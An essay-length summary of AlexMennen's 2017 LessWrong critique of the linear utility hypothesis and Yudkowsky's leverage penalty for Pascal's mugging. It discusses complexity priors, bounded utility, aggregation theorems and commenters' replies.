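# AlexMennen's case against utility linear in people and against Yudkowsky's leverage penalty

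## Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

*Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* is an essay on decision theory that AlexMennen posted to the discussion forum LessWrong on 14 December 2017. It discusses Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger offers, without evidence, to save an enormous number of lives for five dollars, and paying seems correct under the standard theory of rational choice. Mennen argues that the value of an outcome does not grow in proportion to the number of people in it, and that the value people place on outcomes has an upper limit. The essay also criticizes the "leverage penalty", a way of lowering the probability that the stranger is honest, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Mennen argues that the penalty neither explains why people refuse the mugger nor gives a rational agent good reason to refuse.

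### The mugging

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent's choices under risk maximise the probability-weighted average of those numbers, called the expected utility. If saving one life is worth 1, then a 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected utility of 5, which beats saving four people for certain. This calculation assumes that saving fifty lives is worth fifty times as much as saving one, which the definition doesn't require. Mennen calls the general assumption the Linear Utility Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an experience adds the same utility whatever else exists, so n copies of a world are worth n times as much as one copy.

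Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, sets starting probabilities using the complexity prior, a formal version of Occam's razor. A hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the starting probability. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore begins at 2^-20, about one in a million, and needs evidence about a million times more likely if it is true than if it is false to reach even odds. Ordinary observation can provide evidence this strong. Someone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the sequence is right to believe that sequence occurred, even though its prior probability was about one in a million.

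In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky raises the problem that imagined worlds can grow much faster than the programs describing them. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. By 2013 the stranger had become a "Matrix Lord" who offers to save people, often 3↑↑↑3 of them. The arrows are Knuth's notation for repeated operations. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. A very short program can compute this number, so the complexity prior hardly penalises a hypothesis for including it.

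If the Matrix Lord story takes 100 bits to specify, its prior is 2^-100, or roughly 10^-30. A tower of only four 3s (3^3^3^3) is a number about 3.6 trillion digits long, and multiplying it by 2^-100 removes only about thirty of those digits. The real offer is a tower with trillions of levels, so no ordinary amount of extra scepticism would noticeably reduce it.

Smaller offers are much less troublesome. If the mugger promised a googol lives (10^100), one could reply that a full description of the story, including the physics of the higher universe and the Matrix Lord's state of mind, surely needs more than 332 bits, which puts its prior probability below 2^-332, or about 10^-100. For a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the same reply would require a story on the order of a googol bits long. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that Nick Bostrom's version for a philosophy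 journal, which offers only 10^18 days of happiness, misses the difficulty, because Yudkowsky would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of being a Matrix Lord.

The problem arises even without a mugger, because an agent that maximises expected utility has to sum over every hypothesis it can entertain. Consider a toy series in which the k-th hypothesis has probability 2^-k and puts 3↑↑k lives at stake. The first four contributions are 1.5, 6.75, about 950 billion, and a number 3.6 trillion digits long. The terms keep growing, so the sum has no finite value. If some of the hypotheses involve deaths instead of rescues, the running total can swing between huge positive and huge negative numbers, depending on the order of addition. Because the sum doesn't converge, the agent has no well-defined expected utility for paying, refusing or doing anything else (Peter de Blanc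 proved a related theorem). Ordinary prediction avoids this problem because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so the shrinking weights are enough to make the sum converge.

Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI when he first wrote up the puzzle. A person would dismiss the stranger, but an AI that calculated this way would let a tiny chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths override everything else, including the fate of the Earth.

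### Four claims that cannot all stand

The puzzle is a conflict among four claims:

- Utility is linear in lives, so saving n people is n times as good as saving one.
- The probability that the mugger is telling the truth, though tiny, is far above 1/3↑↑↑3.
- One should choose whatever has the highest expected utility.
- One should refuse to pay.

Anyone who accepts linear utility, the maximising rule and the not-quite-so-tiny probability that the mugger is honest has to hand over the money. Mennen gives up linearity, while others give up the rule or pay. The leverage penalty is an attempt to keep both linearity and the rule by assigning a much lower probability to the mugger's honesty.

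Many of the first commenters in 2007 suggested a simpler answer, that the stranger might kill the people if he gets the five dollars and spare them if he doesn't, so the possibilities cancel. This is a familiar answer to Pascal's original wager, where the stakes are infinite and for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it. With finite stakes, though, the cancellation has to be exact. Yudkowsky replied in the thread under *Pascal's Mugging* that a difference in probability of 2 to the minus googolplex, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, is still 3↑↑↑↑3 for all practical purposes. He added in 2013 that even if the priors balanced perfectly, the stranger's saying "save" is bound to be slightly better evidence for one hypothesis than for the other.

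### Where the penalty comes from

The economist Robin Hanson supplied the idea in the same 2007 thread. Other commenters had proposed that scenarios with vast numbers of victims are improbable in themselves. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such scenarios have a low correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. Michael Vassar replied that this was fairly trivial to prove. Yudkowsky then saw the reason, which is that 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't all have sole control over one another's existence. The more people a scenario contains, the smaller the fraction who can be in charge of the rest.

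*Pascal's Muggle* gives a more careful version based on counting. Suppose a person is "solely responsible" for an event if the causal chain leading to it runs through no more than ten people's decisions. At most ten people can then be solely responsible for any one event. Suppose also that no more than ten decisions of similar size determine how a given person's life turns out. Each person then has at most 10 × 10 = 100 controllers. In a population of N, there are at most 100N pairings of controller and controlled. Anyone who controls X people accounts for X of these pairings, so at most 100N/X people can control that many. The chance that a randomly selected person does so is at most 100/X.

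For 3↑↑↑3 lives, the factor of a hundred is negligible, and the prior is about 1/3↑↑↑3. A prior that includes this reduction is called a leverage prior. It shrinks exactly as fast as the stakes grow, so the product of the two stays modest however large the mugger's promise.

A commenter objected in 2007 that the man with the button could threaten to create an astronomically large factory farm, and that it isn't obvious a person should have expected to be one of the pigs. The 2013 version of the argument can do without agents altogether. Yudkowsky wrote that the same reasoning works on bare nodes in a causal graph, where a randomly selected node has at most a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of being in a unique position with respect to 3↑↑↑3 others. The graph has to be finite, but he suggested that if trouble arises only with infinite graphs, the problem may be with infinity.

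Yudkowsky used the case of humanity to show that the leverage penalty doesn't forbid people from believing that they matter a great deal. Roughly 10^11 humans have ever lived, each for no more than about a century. Suppose the galaxies within reach could one day support the equivalent of 10^80 centuries of life, and humans on Earth are jointly responsible for whether that happens. Replacing ten responsible people with 10^11, while keeping the allowance of ten decisions per fate, gives a prior of 10^11 × 10 / 10^80, or 10^-68.

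That is about 226 bits of improbability, and human eyes take in roughly a megabit per second. If the face-value picture is right, only 10^11 of the 10^80 life-centuries belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on a planet like this one, so looking around the room provides evidence of about the required strength. The penalty requires an agent who believes it has great leverage to also believe that its experiences are correspondingly rare. There may be other reasons to doubt the face-value picture; for example, perhaps 10^20 simulated people have the experience of looking around this room for every real person who does. But at stakes of 10^80, the leverage penalty does not force anyone to reject the face-value picture.

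For a number as large as 3↑↑↑3, something like the leverage penalty does follow, because no one's experiences can be distinctive enough to single out one person among that many. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 people, those who hallucinate a meeting with a Matrix Lord by chance will vastly outnumber the one who really meets him.

### The Muggle problem

This has an ugly consequence, which gives *Pascal's Muggle* its title (a Muggle, in the Harry Potter novels, is a person without magic). Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When the man he approaches refuses, the mugger tears open the sky, and an enormous image of him appears with a finger over the button that will save everyone. The man still won't pay. He is willing to believe that the mugger is a Matrix Lord, but not that his five dollars will save a googolplex people. His prior for that was one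 in a googolplex, and he would need on the order of a googol bits of evidence to overcome it. No brain can take in that much. Yudkowsky puts the strongest evidence a human could receive over a century at 10^(10^26) to 1, "at the absurdly most", and the chance that one's neurons rearranged themselves to fake the evidence also limits its strength.

A few days later, the same man's colleague at a physics institute brings him a theory of dark energy. Its equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data, but they also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy for computation and create around a googolplex people. Everyone now alive would then be in a position to wreck or secure that future. He tells her that the equations must therefore be wrong, whatever the telescopes show. The leverage prior rules the theory out even though nobody is asking for money and the evidence is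 scientifically respectable.

Yudkowsky considers two more sensible ways for the man to behave once the sky has opened. In one, he keeps the leverage prior, updates on the evidence as usual, and pays. The torn sky is at least a billion times likelier if the mugger's story is true, so the probability rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3. Multiplying by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives a billion expected lives saved for five dollars. The man pays even though he remains all but certain that the mugger is lying. The value he places on the deal depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number of lives promised, so it would be the same if the mugger had said 3↑↑↑4. Yudkowsky thought this less stupid than just standing there, but he found it overly clever, and it made him "a bit nervous" that someone would hand over money for a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good.

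Yudkowsky's own reaction would be what he calls a super-update. Before seeing any miracle, he refuses to pay, and he grants that refusing commits him to giving the mugger's claim a probability on the order of 1/3↑↑↑3. "I don't see any way of escaping that part," he says. The mugger asks whether a fallible human could make 3↑↑↑3 statements with that much confidence and be wrong only about once. He answers that no human could, but that general fallibility can't raise the probability of every arbitrary claim, or the probabilities would add up to more than 1. If the sky does open, he concludes that his prior was a mistake, rather than multiplying it by a billion. He then pays and listens to whatever the mugger has to say about estimating probabilities.

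The mugger has a good reply. If a torn sky would make Yudkowsky take the offer seriously, and a torn sky can't be stronger evidence than 10^(10^26) to 1, then consistency requires him to assign the offer a probability of at least 10^-(10^26) before the sky tears. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, that probability is high enough that he should pay now. Yudkowsky concedes the inconsistency but defends it as a consequence of limited computing power, using an analogy from mathematics. Someone who accepts a set of axioms but hasn't worked out all their consequences might give a theorem X a probability of 50%. Shown a lemma Y, which plainly follows from the axioms and plainly implies X, the same person gives "X and Y" 90%. The two answers are inconsistent, because a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts. Asked about X again, the person now says 91%, having learned only what the axioms already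 implied.

Yudkowsky argues that a tiny prior can be corrected in the same way. A reasoner with finite time assigns tiny probabilities to hypotheses it hasn't examined closely, partly so that its probabilities sum to 1. If it gave one of these hypotheses a probability of 10^-100 in advance and then received evidence favouring it by 10^10 to 1, it should suspect both the evidence and the original estimate instead of simply updating to 10^-90. A well-calibrated agent shouldn't encounter such evidence until it is ten billion days old. Yudkowsky insists that the evidence must actually arrive and that imagining it isn't enough. Mennen's objections to the penalty are largely about this part of the argument.

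### Adding complexity, and a picture of reality to match

A leverage penalty alone doesn't solve the problem. At a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, five dollars buys one expected life, which is a pretty good bargain, and the mugger can haggle by offering to save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. The expected total is also infinite, because a 1/n chance of saving n lives contributes exactly 1 to it, and there is one such term for 3↑↑↑3 lives, another for 3↑↑↑3 + 1, and so on without end. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the complexity penalty alongside the leverage penalty. Each term then shrinks from 1 to 2 to the power of minus the complexity of its hypothesis, and since those weights have a finite total, the sum should converge.

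He then asks what, if anything, such a prior describes. Probabilities are supposed to be about the world, and two unrelated penalties that happen to make the arithmetic work might not fit any possible world. The best candidate he found is a Tegmark Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe has a share of "magical reality fluid" that halves with every extra bit in its program, and that share is divided among the causal elements inside it. In a universe of 3↑↑↑3 elements, each one gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's realness. The total across all universes is finite and can come to 1. Quantum mechanics is a loose precedent, since its amplitudes seem to divide a fixed quantity of realness among branching worlds. Infinite universes would have to be ruled out, or there would have to be a well-defined way to divide a finite amount of realness within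 them. Yudkowsky deliberately gave the fluid a silly name because he was confused about the subject and didn't want to mistake his vocabulary for a solution.

Yudkowsky ends *Pascal's Muggle* by admitting that his overall proposal is "both recent and weak even by my standards" and that somebody might find flaws in it within an hour of publication. He first described the problem as semi-open, then later changed that to wide-open. He saw no good alternative to some sort of leverage penalty, given that the expected utilities have to converge, and he invited readers to suggest one. Mennen suggested dropping the assumption that 3↑↑↑3 lives are worth 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one.

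## Is utility linear in the number of people?

Mennen's Linear Utility Hypothesis can be written as a formula. If a world containing nothing has utility 0, the utility of any other world is a plain sum:

U(world) = u(experience 1) + u(experience 2) + …

Each term depends only on the experience itself, and not on the other terms or on how many of them there are.

For an agent that maximises expected utility, the hypothesis also determines how to rank gambles: n good lives for certain are as good as a 50% chance of 2n. Yudkowsky reasons this way in *Feeling Moral*, where he calls it foolish to save 400 lives for certain when one could take a 90% chance of saving 500. The gamble saves 450 lives on average, and he adds that "lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility".

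The hypothesis doesn't say that utility is linear in money, which hardly anyone believes. It also goes well beyond the claim that more good lives are always better. Consider the function U(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K), with K set at 10^15 lives. Every additional life raises U, but U never reaches 1. (Mennen doesn't propose this or any other formula. He thinks human values are too complicated for one.)

### Why small numbers look linear

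The same function shows why linearity seems natural. On this function, saving 20,000 lives is worth ten times as much as saving 2,000, to within one part in a billion, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch and 20,000 is tiny next to 10^15. Mennen is sympathetic to a common argument of this kind, that someone should pay ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000. Even if the curve has kinks, a person who doesn't know what the rest of the universe contains can't tell where they are, and so has no reason to treat the next thousand birds differently from the last thousand.

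Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove a formal version of this in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). They show that several types of theory on which the value of a world is not a sum over individuals behave more and more like a sum as the population unaffected by one's choice grows. One example is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare. In a world of a trillion people at welfare 5, adding a thousand people at welfare 8 raises the average by about three billionths, and adding two thousand raises it by almost exactly twice as much. In the published version (2024), they conclude that arguments from the size of future populations may succeed in practice even for people who reject additivity.

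None of this makes utility linear over its whole range. Mennen objects that the argument only covers choices whose effects are small relative to everything that matters, while the effects in Pascal's mugging are supposed to be enormous. The example function is flat at 10^100 lives. A defender of linearity could reply that the universe may be so large that even 10^100 lives are a small part of it. But Mennen isn't convinced that people can only influence a tiny portion of what they value, and a mugger can always name a number larger than any finite background population.

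### The gamble on 10^100 lives

Mennen's main evidence against the hypothesis is a choice between two futures. In one, humanity grows into a civilization of 10^100 people living long and happy lives. In the other, there is a 10% chance of a civilization of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance that humanity goes extinct right now. Linearity values the sure thing at 10^100 and the gamble at 0.1 × 10^102 = 10^101, which makes the gamble ten times better. Mennen thinks almost everyone would choose the sure thing and would consider the gamble crazy. (He is guessing here, as he offers no survey.)

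Most of the usual replies to the mugger, including the leverage penalty, don't apply here because a 10% chance isn't tiny and a hundredfold gain isn't absurdly large. The case tests whether utility keeps rising in proportion to population when the population is already huge.

In his other case, one person chooses between living normally for n more years and living the next year normally, having the memory of it erased, and then repeating that year n times, with an erasure each time. Suppose the person has 40 years left, worth an average of 10 units each, and the coming year is worth 12. The normal life adds up to 400 and the repeated year to 41 × 12 = 492. Mennen expects pretty much everyone to choose the normal life anyway, because people care how their experiences relate to one another.

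The repeated year involves no risk and no large numbers, so it tests whether the value of an experience is independent of what accompanies it. One could accept Mennen's verdict here and still hold that whole lives, each valued as a unit, add up linearly. The mugger needs only the claim about whole lives, so the 10^100 case matters more for the mugging.

 

### Replies to the gamble

Several commenters objected that extinction should count as worse than zero. If it has a utility of −X, the gamble is worth 10^101 − 0.9X, which falls below 10^100 only if X is greater than 10^101, or ten times the population of the guaranteed civilization. The penalty would also have to grow with the populations. If both are a thousand times larger, it has to exceed 10^104, so a penalty of 10^102, which was enough in the original case, would no longer be enough. Mennen adds that the hypothesis gives no reason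 for an extra penalty, since extinction just means that the future people don't exist, and the sum already reflects that.

One commenter accepted this and went further, saying that no finite number of lives in a utopia would justify a 90% chance of extinction. Mennen called that a reasonable value judgement, but not one that the Linear Utility Hypothesis would predict. Applying a penalty that grows with the size of the offer is one way to give up linearity.

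Perhaps people refuse the gamble because they dislike risk, and not because extra lives matter less. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, distinguish two theories of risk aversion. Under expected utility theory, risk aversion means that each additional unit of the good adds less utility. Someone could say that the goodness of a world is linear in lives while the utility used for decisions is not, but that concedes Mennen's point, because his hypothesis is about utility. The other theory, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, keeps utility the same and transforms the probabilities. If the transformation squares them, a 10% chance gets a weight of 1%, and the gamble is worth 0.01 × 10^102 = 10^100, exactly as much as the sure thing. Under a slightly more cautious transformation, it would be worth less. So the case refutes only the combination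 of linear utility and maximising expected utility. Squaring is little help against the mugger, though, since it turns a probability of 2^-100 into 2^-200, which is still vastly larger than 1/3↑↑↑3.

Another commenter suspected scope insensitivity, the tendency for people's concern to barely change when the number of victims does. Here, people may be comparing the exponents, 100 and 102, which look nearly the same. Mennen agrees that scope insensitivity is irrational in most contexts, but he can't accept that he "really should" risk a 90% chance of destroying everything for a hundredfold increase after humanity has already won "pretty decisively". He grants that there is no objective way to separate a preference from a bias, and thinks a strongly held preference should stand when the arguments against it are weak. To check whether the exponents are misleading people, we can describe the gamble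 without them, as a 10% chance of a hundred times as many people and a 90% chance of none, and it doesn't sound much more attractive.

One commenter objected more broadly that ethics shouldn't just record intuitions. He suspected that his own donations wouldn't change if the best charities were ten times as effective, but he didn't conclude that his real values ignore how many people he helps. Mennen replied that overruling an intuition takes an explicit reason, and that there is one for valuing 10,000 lives ten times as much as 1,000. He argued that both numbers are tiny compared with the total population, so any other ratio would require a sharp bend in the utility curve at just that point, and nobody thinks the trade-off would change if the world had a few thousand more people in it. He said he had seen no comparable reason for astronomical numbers.

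The commenter who raised the point about exponents did not share his intuition and said he would tentatively take the gamble. He doubted that the survival of civilization could compare with the number of lives at stake, though he knew he was probably in a minority. Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* offers a way to make such choices easier to accept. Carlsmith would give up saving one person for certain to get a coin flip that saves five, and would give up saving five for certain to get one that saves fifteen. Together, these preferences imply that he should give up saving one person for certain to get a gamble that saves fifteen if two coins both land heads, even though that gamble will probably save nobody.

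We can split Mennen's gamble in the same way, into ten steps that each multiply the population by about 1.58 and carry a 21% risk of extinction. Someone willing to take every step should be willing to take the whole gamble. But the argument works only if a person accepts the odds at every scale, and someone who wouldn't take a 21% risk of losing 10^100 happy lives for a chance at 58% more will refuse the first step.

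### Experiences valued for their own sake

Mennen wrote in 2017 that he had never seen anyone defend the hypothesis itself, but some comments defended it. One commenter argued that if the rest of the universe affects how much a person's experience is worth, then it seems that one values the experience only for its relation to other things, and not for its own sake. The commenter conceded that relations matter too, and proposed "LUH+", in which utility has a linear term plus a term for relations between experiences.

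LUH+ can handle the repeated year, because its second term can reward a varied life. It has more trouble with the 10^100 case, where the linear term dominates and again favours the gamble unless the relational term grows as fast as the population. Mennen considered the idea underspecified and not viable as it stood. He also denied that valuing experiences for their own sake implies linearity, since the value of each additional experience could still fall towards zero. He put the burden of proof on those who claim that human values are linear, because a function picked at random from all those that assign numbers to worlds would almost never be linear.

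The commenter then proposed a weaker version, in which an experience has value the first time it occurs anywhere and none after that. This greatly reduces the value of the mugger's offer, because there are far fewer than 3↑↑↑3 possible human experiences. Mennen thought it was too harsh to give repeated experiences no value. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, nearly every experience also occurs in some other branch, yet people who believe in that interpretation still don't think it is fine to die in this branch. A long chain of imperceptible changes can also connect two very different experiences, so there is no clear line between "same" and "different". He preferred a gradual discount, in which marginal value falls faster the more similar the experiences are.

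That discount explains much less about the 10^100 case than about the mugger. If each of the 29,000 days in a long life could go in ten noticeably different ways, there would be 10^29,000 possible lives, and 10^102 people could all live very different ones. To reject the gamble because lives would be too similar, one would have to discount lives that are not much alike.

### Whether distant people matter to local choices

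People also defend linearity by saying that distant events can't affect what is good to do here if they will never interact with anything here. Mennen regards this as a more appealing restatement of the hypothesis, true of most decisions but not all. Distant people may have preferences about the rest of the universe, much as dead friends had wishes that the living still respect. He also imagines that Alice and Bob are both in danger and a rescuer can save only one of them. The rescuer then learns that someone has just copied Alice, and that the other Alice is on her way to a distant planet to live out her life. Mennen counts this in favour of saving Bob, because the rescue is a matter of life or death for Bob but "merely a matter of one life or two" for Alice.

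Wei Dai had described a similar case in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. A hundred identical simulations of humanity are running, and their operators are almost out of money. They can keep one simulation and shut down the other 99, or take a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and otherwise lose them all. Either way, the expected number of remaining simulations is one, so the options are equally good if utility is linear in the number of copies. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies seem to add little. A commenter asked whether indifference would look more reasonable if somebody else were certain to keep another fifty copies running. If it would, then the choice depends on which copies are running elsewhere.

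Intuitions about suffering, however, suggest that identical copies count separately. A commenter in that thread quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. Under Mennen's essay, a commenter observed that a pig on a factory farm doesn't care whether other pigs are having the same experience, and just wants the suffering to stop. Mennen answered that identical copies think the same thoughts and make the same claims, so they must have the same preferences, and none can have a preference about itself in particular. The commenter disagreed, arguing that if an upload points at itself and someone copies it, the result is many individuals each pointing at themselves. That seems right, since two people who both say "save me" are asking for different things. Even if Mennen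 is right about exact copies, his argument doesn't apply to ordinary people, who aren't copies of anyone.

The case for ignoring distant people is stronger when put in terms of risk. If utility has a ceiling and wonderful things in remote galaxies have brought the universe close to it, then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would barely improve the universe, which Beckstead and Thomas find implausible. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes a similar complaint about rankings that depend on events in ancient Egypt. The bounded function 1 − e^(−n/K) avoids part of this problem, because any number of distant people who are certain to exist reduce the value of every local option by the same factor, so they never change which option for helping people is best.

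Distant people can change the bounded function's ranking of options when their existence is uncertain. Adapting an example from Beckstead and Thomas, suppose one option has a 10% chance of creating an enormous number of lives here, and the other has a trillionth of that chance of creating a trillionth as many, say 30K. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that another galaxy, which nobody here can affect, will contain 30K lives in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. In those cases, utility is already within about 10^-13 of its ceiling, so the new lives add almost nothing. The second option pays off when the universe would otherwise be empty, so the bounded function ranks it higher, a reversal that never happens with linear utility.

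But the principle that distant people never matter can't hold in full generality either. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, considers a lottery W that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and lotteries X and Y that have the same probabilities but create one life fewer each time. W is clearly better than either. If distant lives make no difference, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. Russell then links the outcomes with a coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one; on tails, they swap. X and Y still have the odds described, but together they always create as many lives as two Ws, so the supposedly better pair has the same population in every case. The contradiction depends on lotteries with no upper limit, and Russell finds that restricted versions of the principle,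 with some stronger assumptions, still support long-shot gambles on vast numbers of lives.

### From von Neumann and Morgenstern to Harsanyi

Some people had cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to Mennen in defence of linearity, and he dismissed it as a non sequitur. The theorem proves that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function represents them. The agent's choices determine the utilities. If extinction has utility 0 and the agent is indifferent between 10^100 lives for certain and a 50% chance of 10^102, with extinction otherwise, then 10^100 lives have half the utility of 10^102. An agent who would demand a 99% chance is just as consistent. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states that the function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that one may multiply it by a positive constant and add any constant.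 This changes the unit and the zero point, but it can't make a nonlinear function linear.

The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is more relevant. It assumes that a group and each of its members have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant (*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, 2025).

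An example with two people shows why. Suppose the group treats them equally, so that utilities of (6, 0) and (0, 6) are equally good, and a coin flip between them is as good as either. The flip gives each person an expected utility of 3, so both are indifferent between it and a certain (3, 3). The group must then be indifferent too, so (6, 0) is exactly as good as (3, 3), and only the total matters.

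This argument is much stronger than the one about birds, because it doesn't require the numbers to be small relative to anything. Helping a million members of the group is a million times as good as giving one of them the same help. A group with a ceiling on its utility would have to reject some gambles that every member was willing to accept. Allowing small exceptions to the unanimity condition changes little, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum.

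However, the theorem assumes a fixed population. In Mennen's main case, the choice affects who will exist, and the theorem doesn't cover the utility of someone who never exists. The population isn't fixed in the mugging either, since the 3↑↑↑3 people exist only if the mugger is honest. Harsanyi's theorem is a good reason to value existing people linearly, but it doesn't determine how much better a civilization of 10^102 people is than one of 10^100.

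Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, extend the approach to populations that vary. They find that a rule can ignore people who are certain to exist and unaffected by the choice without being a sum, because rules that multiply a value for each person also ignore them. (The function 1 − e^(−n/K) does so for the same reason.) To get a sum, they add a condition of risk neutrality in population size, which means that 10 billion equally good lives are just as good as a fifty-fifty chance of 5 billion or 15 billion. Anyone who agrees with Mennen about the 10^100 case will reject that condition at large scales. The condition doesn't cover gambles that risk extinction, but replacing extinction with a thousand survivors would hardly make his gamble more appealing. Using this theorem to defend linearity against Mennen therefore assumes the point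 in dispute.

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) do not use it in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. Their central condition concerns people who are certain to exist, such as Bob in their example. Two states are equally likely, and Ann exists only in the first, where her welfare is 1 whatever anyone chooses. One option gives Bob 1 in the first state and 7 in the second, and the other gives him 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The second option should be better, because it gives Bob a better lottery and doesn't affect Ann. Together with some other conditions, this principle implies that one should maximise the expected value of a sum over people.

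Applying a ceiling to total welfare gives the opposite answer. The totals are 2 and 7 under the first option, and 10 and 1 under the second. With the function 1 − e^(−total), the first option has an expected utility of about 0.93 and the second about 0.82. To keep his verdict on the 10^100 case, Mennen would have to reject at least one of the theorem's conditions, most obviously the one that makes Bob's better lottery decisive. He could say that Ann's existence affects how much Bob's welfare adds, which is what denying the Linear Utility Hypothesis means, but that is an odd reason to give Bob for choosing the option that is worse for him.

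## Mennen's objections to the leverage penalty

Mennen says the leverage penalty isn't why people turn the mugger down, because nobody gives the mugger's story a probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. He also says it would be a bad reason for a perfectly rational agent with linear utility to refuse, even if the agent had unlimited computing power. His objection about people holds up fairly well, but his original argument about ideal agents didn't, and he later replaced it with a different one.

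### The side bet

Handing over five dollars doesn't show that someone believes the mugger, since at these stakes even a tiny probability can justify it. Mennen removes the enormous stakes to find out what people believe. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, then says that if he was telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some proposition X is also true. X is fairly unlikely on its face. Later, a third party offers a bet on X.

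Suppose X is the claim that a certain horse, which normally has a one-in-a-thousand chance, will win tomorrow's race, and a bookmaker offers 100 to 1. Ordinarily, a one-dollar bet on this horse would lose about 90 cents on average. Someone who now thinks there is a 10% chance that the mugger is honest should give the horse slightly more than a 10% chance of winning, and can expect to gain about nine dollars. Someone with a leverage prior has raised the probability that the mugger is honest only to something like 10^9/3↑↑↑3, so their estimate of the horse's chances is effectively unchanged and they should still expect to lose about 90 cents. Mennen expects that people would be confused and cautious but would still give the tip some weight, which would mean that they don't have a leverage prior.

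The test isn't conclusive, because the man who refuses to pay in *Pascal's Muggle* is willing to believe that the mugger is a Matrix Lord, just not one who will save that many people. A lesser Matrix Lord might also know about horse races, so one could take the bet and still reject the number. One commenter asked what evidence could suggest that the mugger has power over 3↑↑↑3 people rather than 10^100. Mennen answered that the mugger says so, and that he has earned some credibility by proving other things that seemed just as absurd. Mennen seems right, since keeping the leverage prior at that point requires being more certain that the mugger is exaggerating than anyone has reason to be about any speaker.

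Mennen also asks what it would mean to assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to something. It could mean accepting bets at those odds, but that requires a currency whose utility stays roughly linear up to 3↑↑↑3 units, and whether such a currency exists is the point in dispute. With ordinary payoffs, it can only mean acting as if the probability were zero and continuing to do so after any evidence a human could receive, so someone who plans to change their mind if the sky opens hasn't assigned that probability.

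### Imagining the torn sky

Yudkowsky does plan to change his mind, by a superupdate, and he defends this with his analogy of the theorem and the lemma. Mennen thinks the analogy works against Yudkowsky, because thinking about the lemma is enough to change one's mind in the mathematical case, whereas Yudkowsky insists that the sky must actually tear before he changes his.

A closer analogy would be an agent who starts at 1/3↑↑↑3 and is then asked what it would believe if the sky tore open. It answers that it would still be pretty sceptical, and would give the mugger perhaps one chance in a thousand. It puts the chance of ever seeing such a thing at about 10^-12. The mugger's story must be at least as probable as the story and the torn sky together, so the agent should now assign it at least

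10^-3 × 10^-12 = 10^-15.

With linear utility, that is more than enough to make it pay.

Mennen adds that such an agent was already badly calibrated. A coherent agent's present probability is the average of the probabilities it might hold later, so a credence of 1% can have at most a 2% chance of justifiably becoming 50%. In general, a credence of p has at most a p/q chance of justifiably rising to q. An agent that starts at 1/3↑↑↑3 therefore has at most a 10^15/3↑↑↑3 chance of justifiably reaching 10^-15. But this agent reached it just because somebody described a torn sky, and such descriptions are not rare on LessWrong.

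Yudkowsky's excuse is limited computing power. Mennen replies that anyone who has thought of the scenario and worked out its consequences evidently has enough. In Yudkowsky's defence, the figures 10^-3 and 10^-12 are guesses, and it's easy to imagine being convinced of almost anything. But even if their product is too high by a factor of a trillion, the corrected figure is 10^-27, which is still far too large to offset 3↑↑↑3 lives.

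The other part of the excuse is that probabilities have to sum to 1. This does force nearly infinitesimal probabilities on most of the whole numbers up to 3↑↑↑3, because there are so many of them, but not on 3↑↑↑3 itself, which has a very short description. The complexity prior sums to 1 and still gives a 100-bit hypothesis a probability of about 10^-30, because it assigns very little probability to the numbers that nobody could ever write down. No computer can calculate that prior exactly, but even an equal split among all the hypotheses a person could consider would give each one more than 10^-(10^26), because a person can't consider anywhere near 10^(10^26) of them. Mennen proposes 10^-(10^26) as the minimum probability for any empirical claim and calls this a "strong Cromwell's rule". The ordinary Cromwell's rule only forbids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

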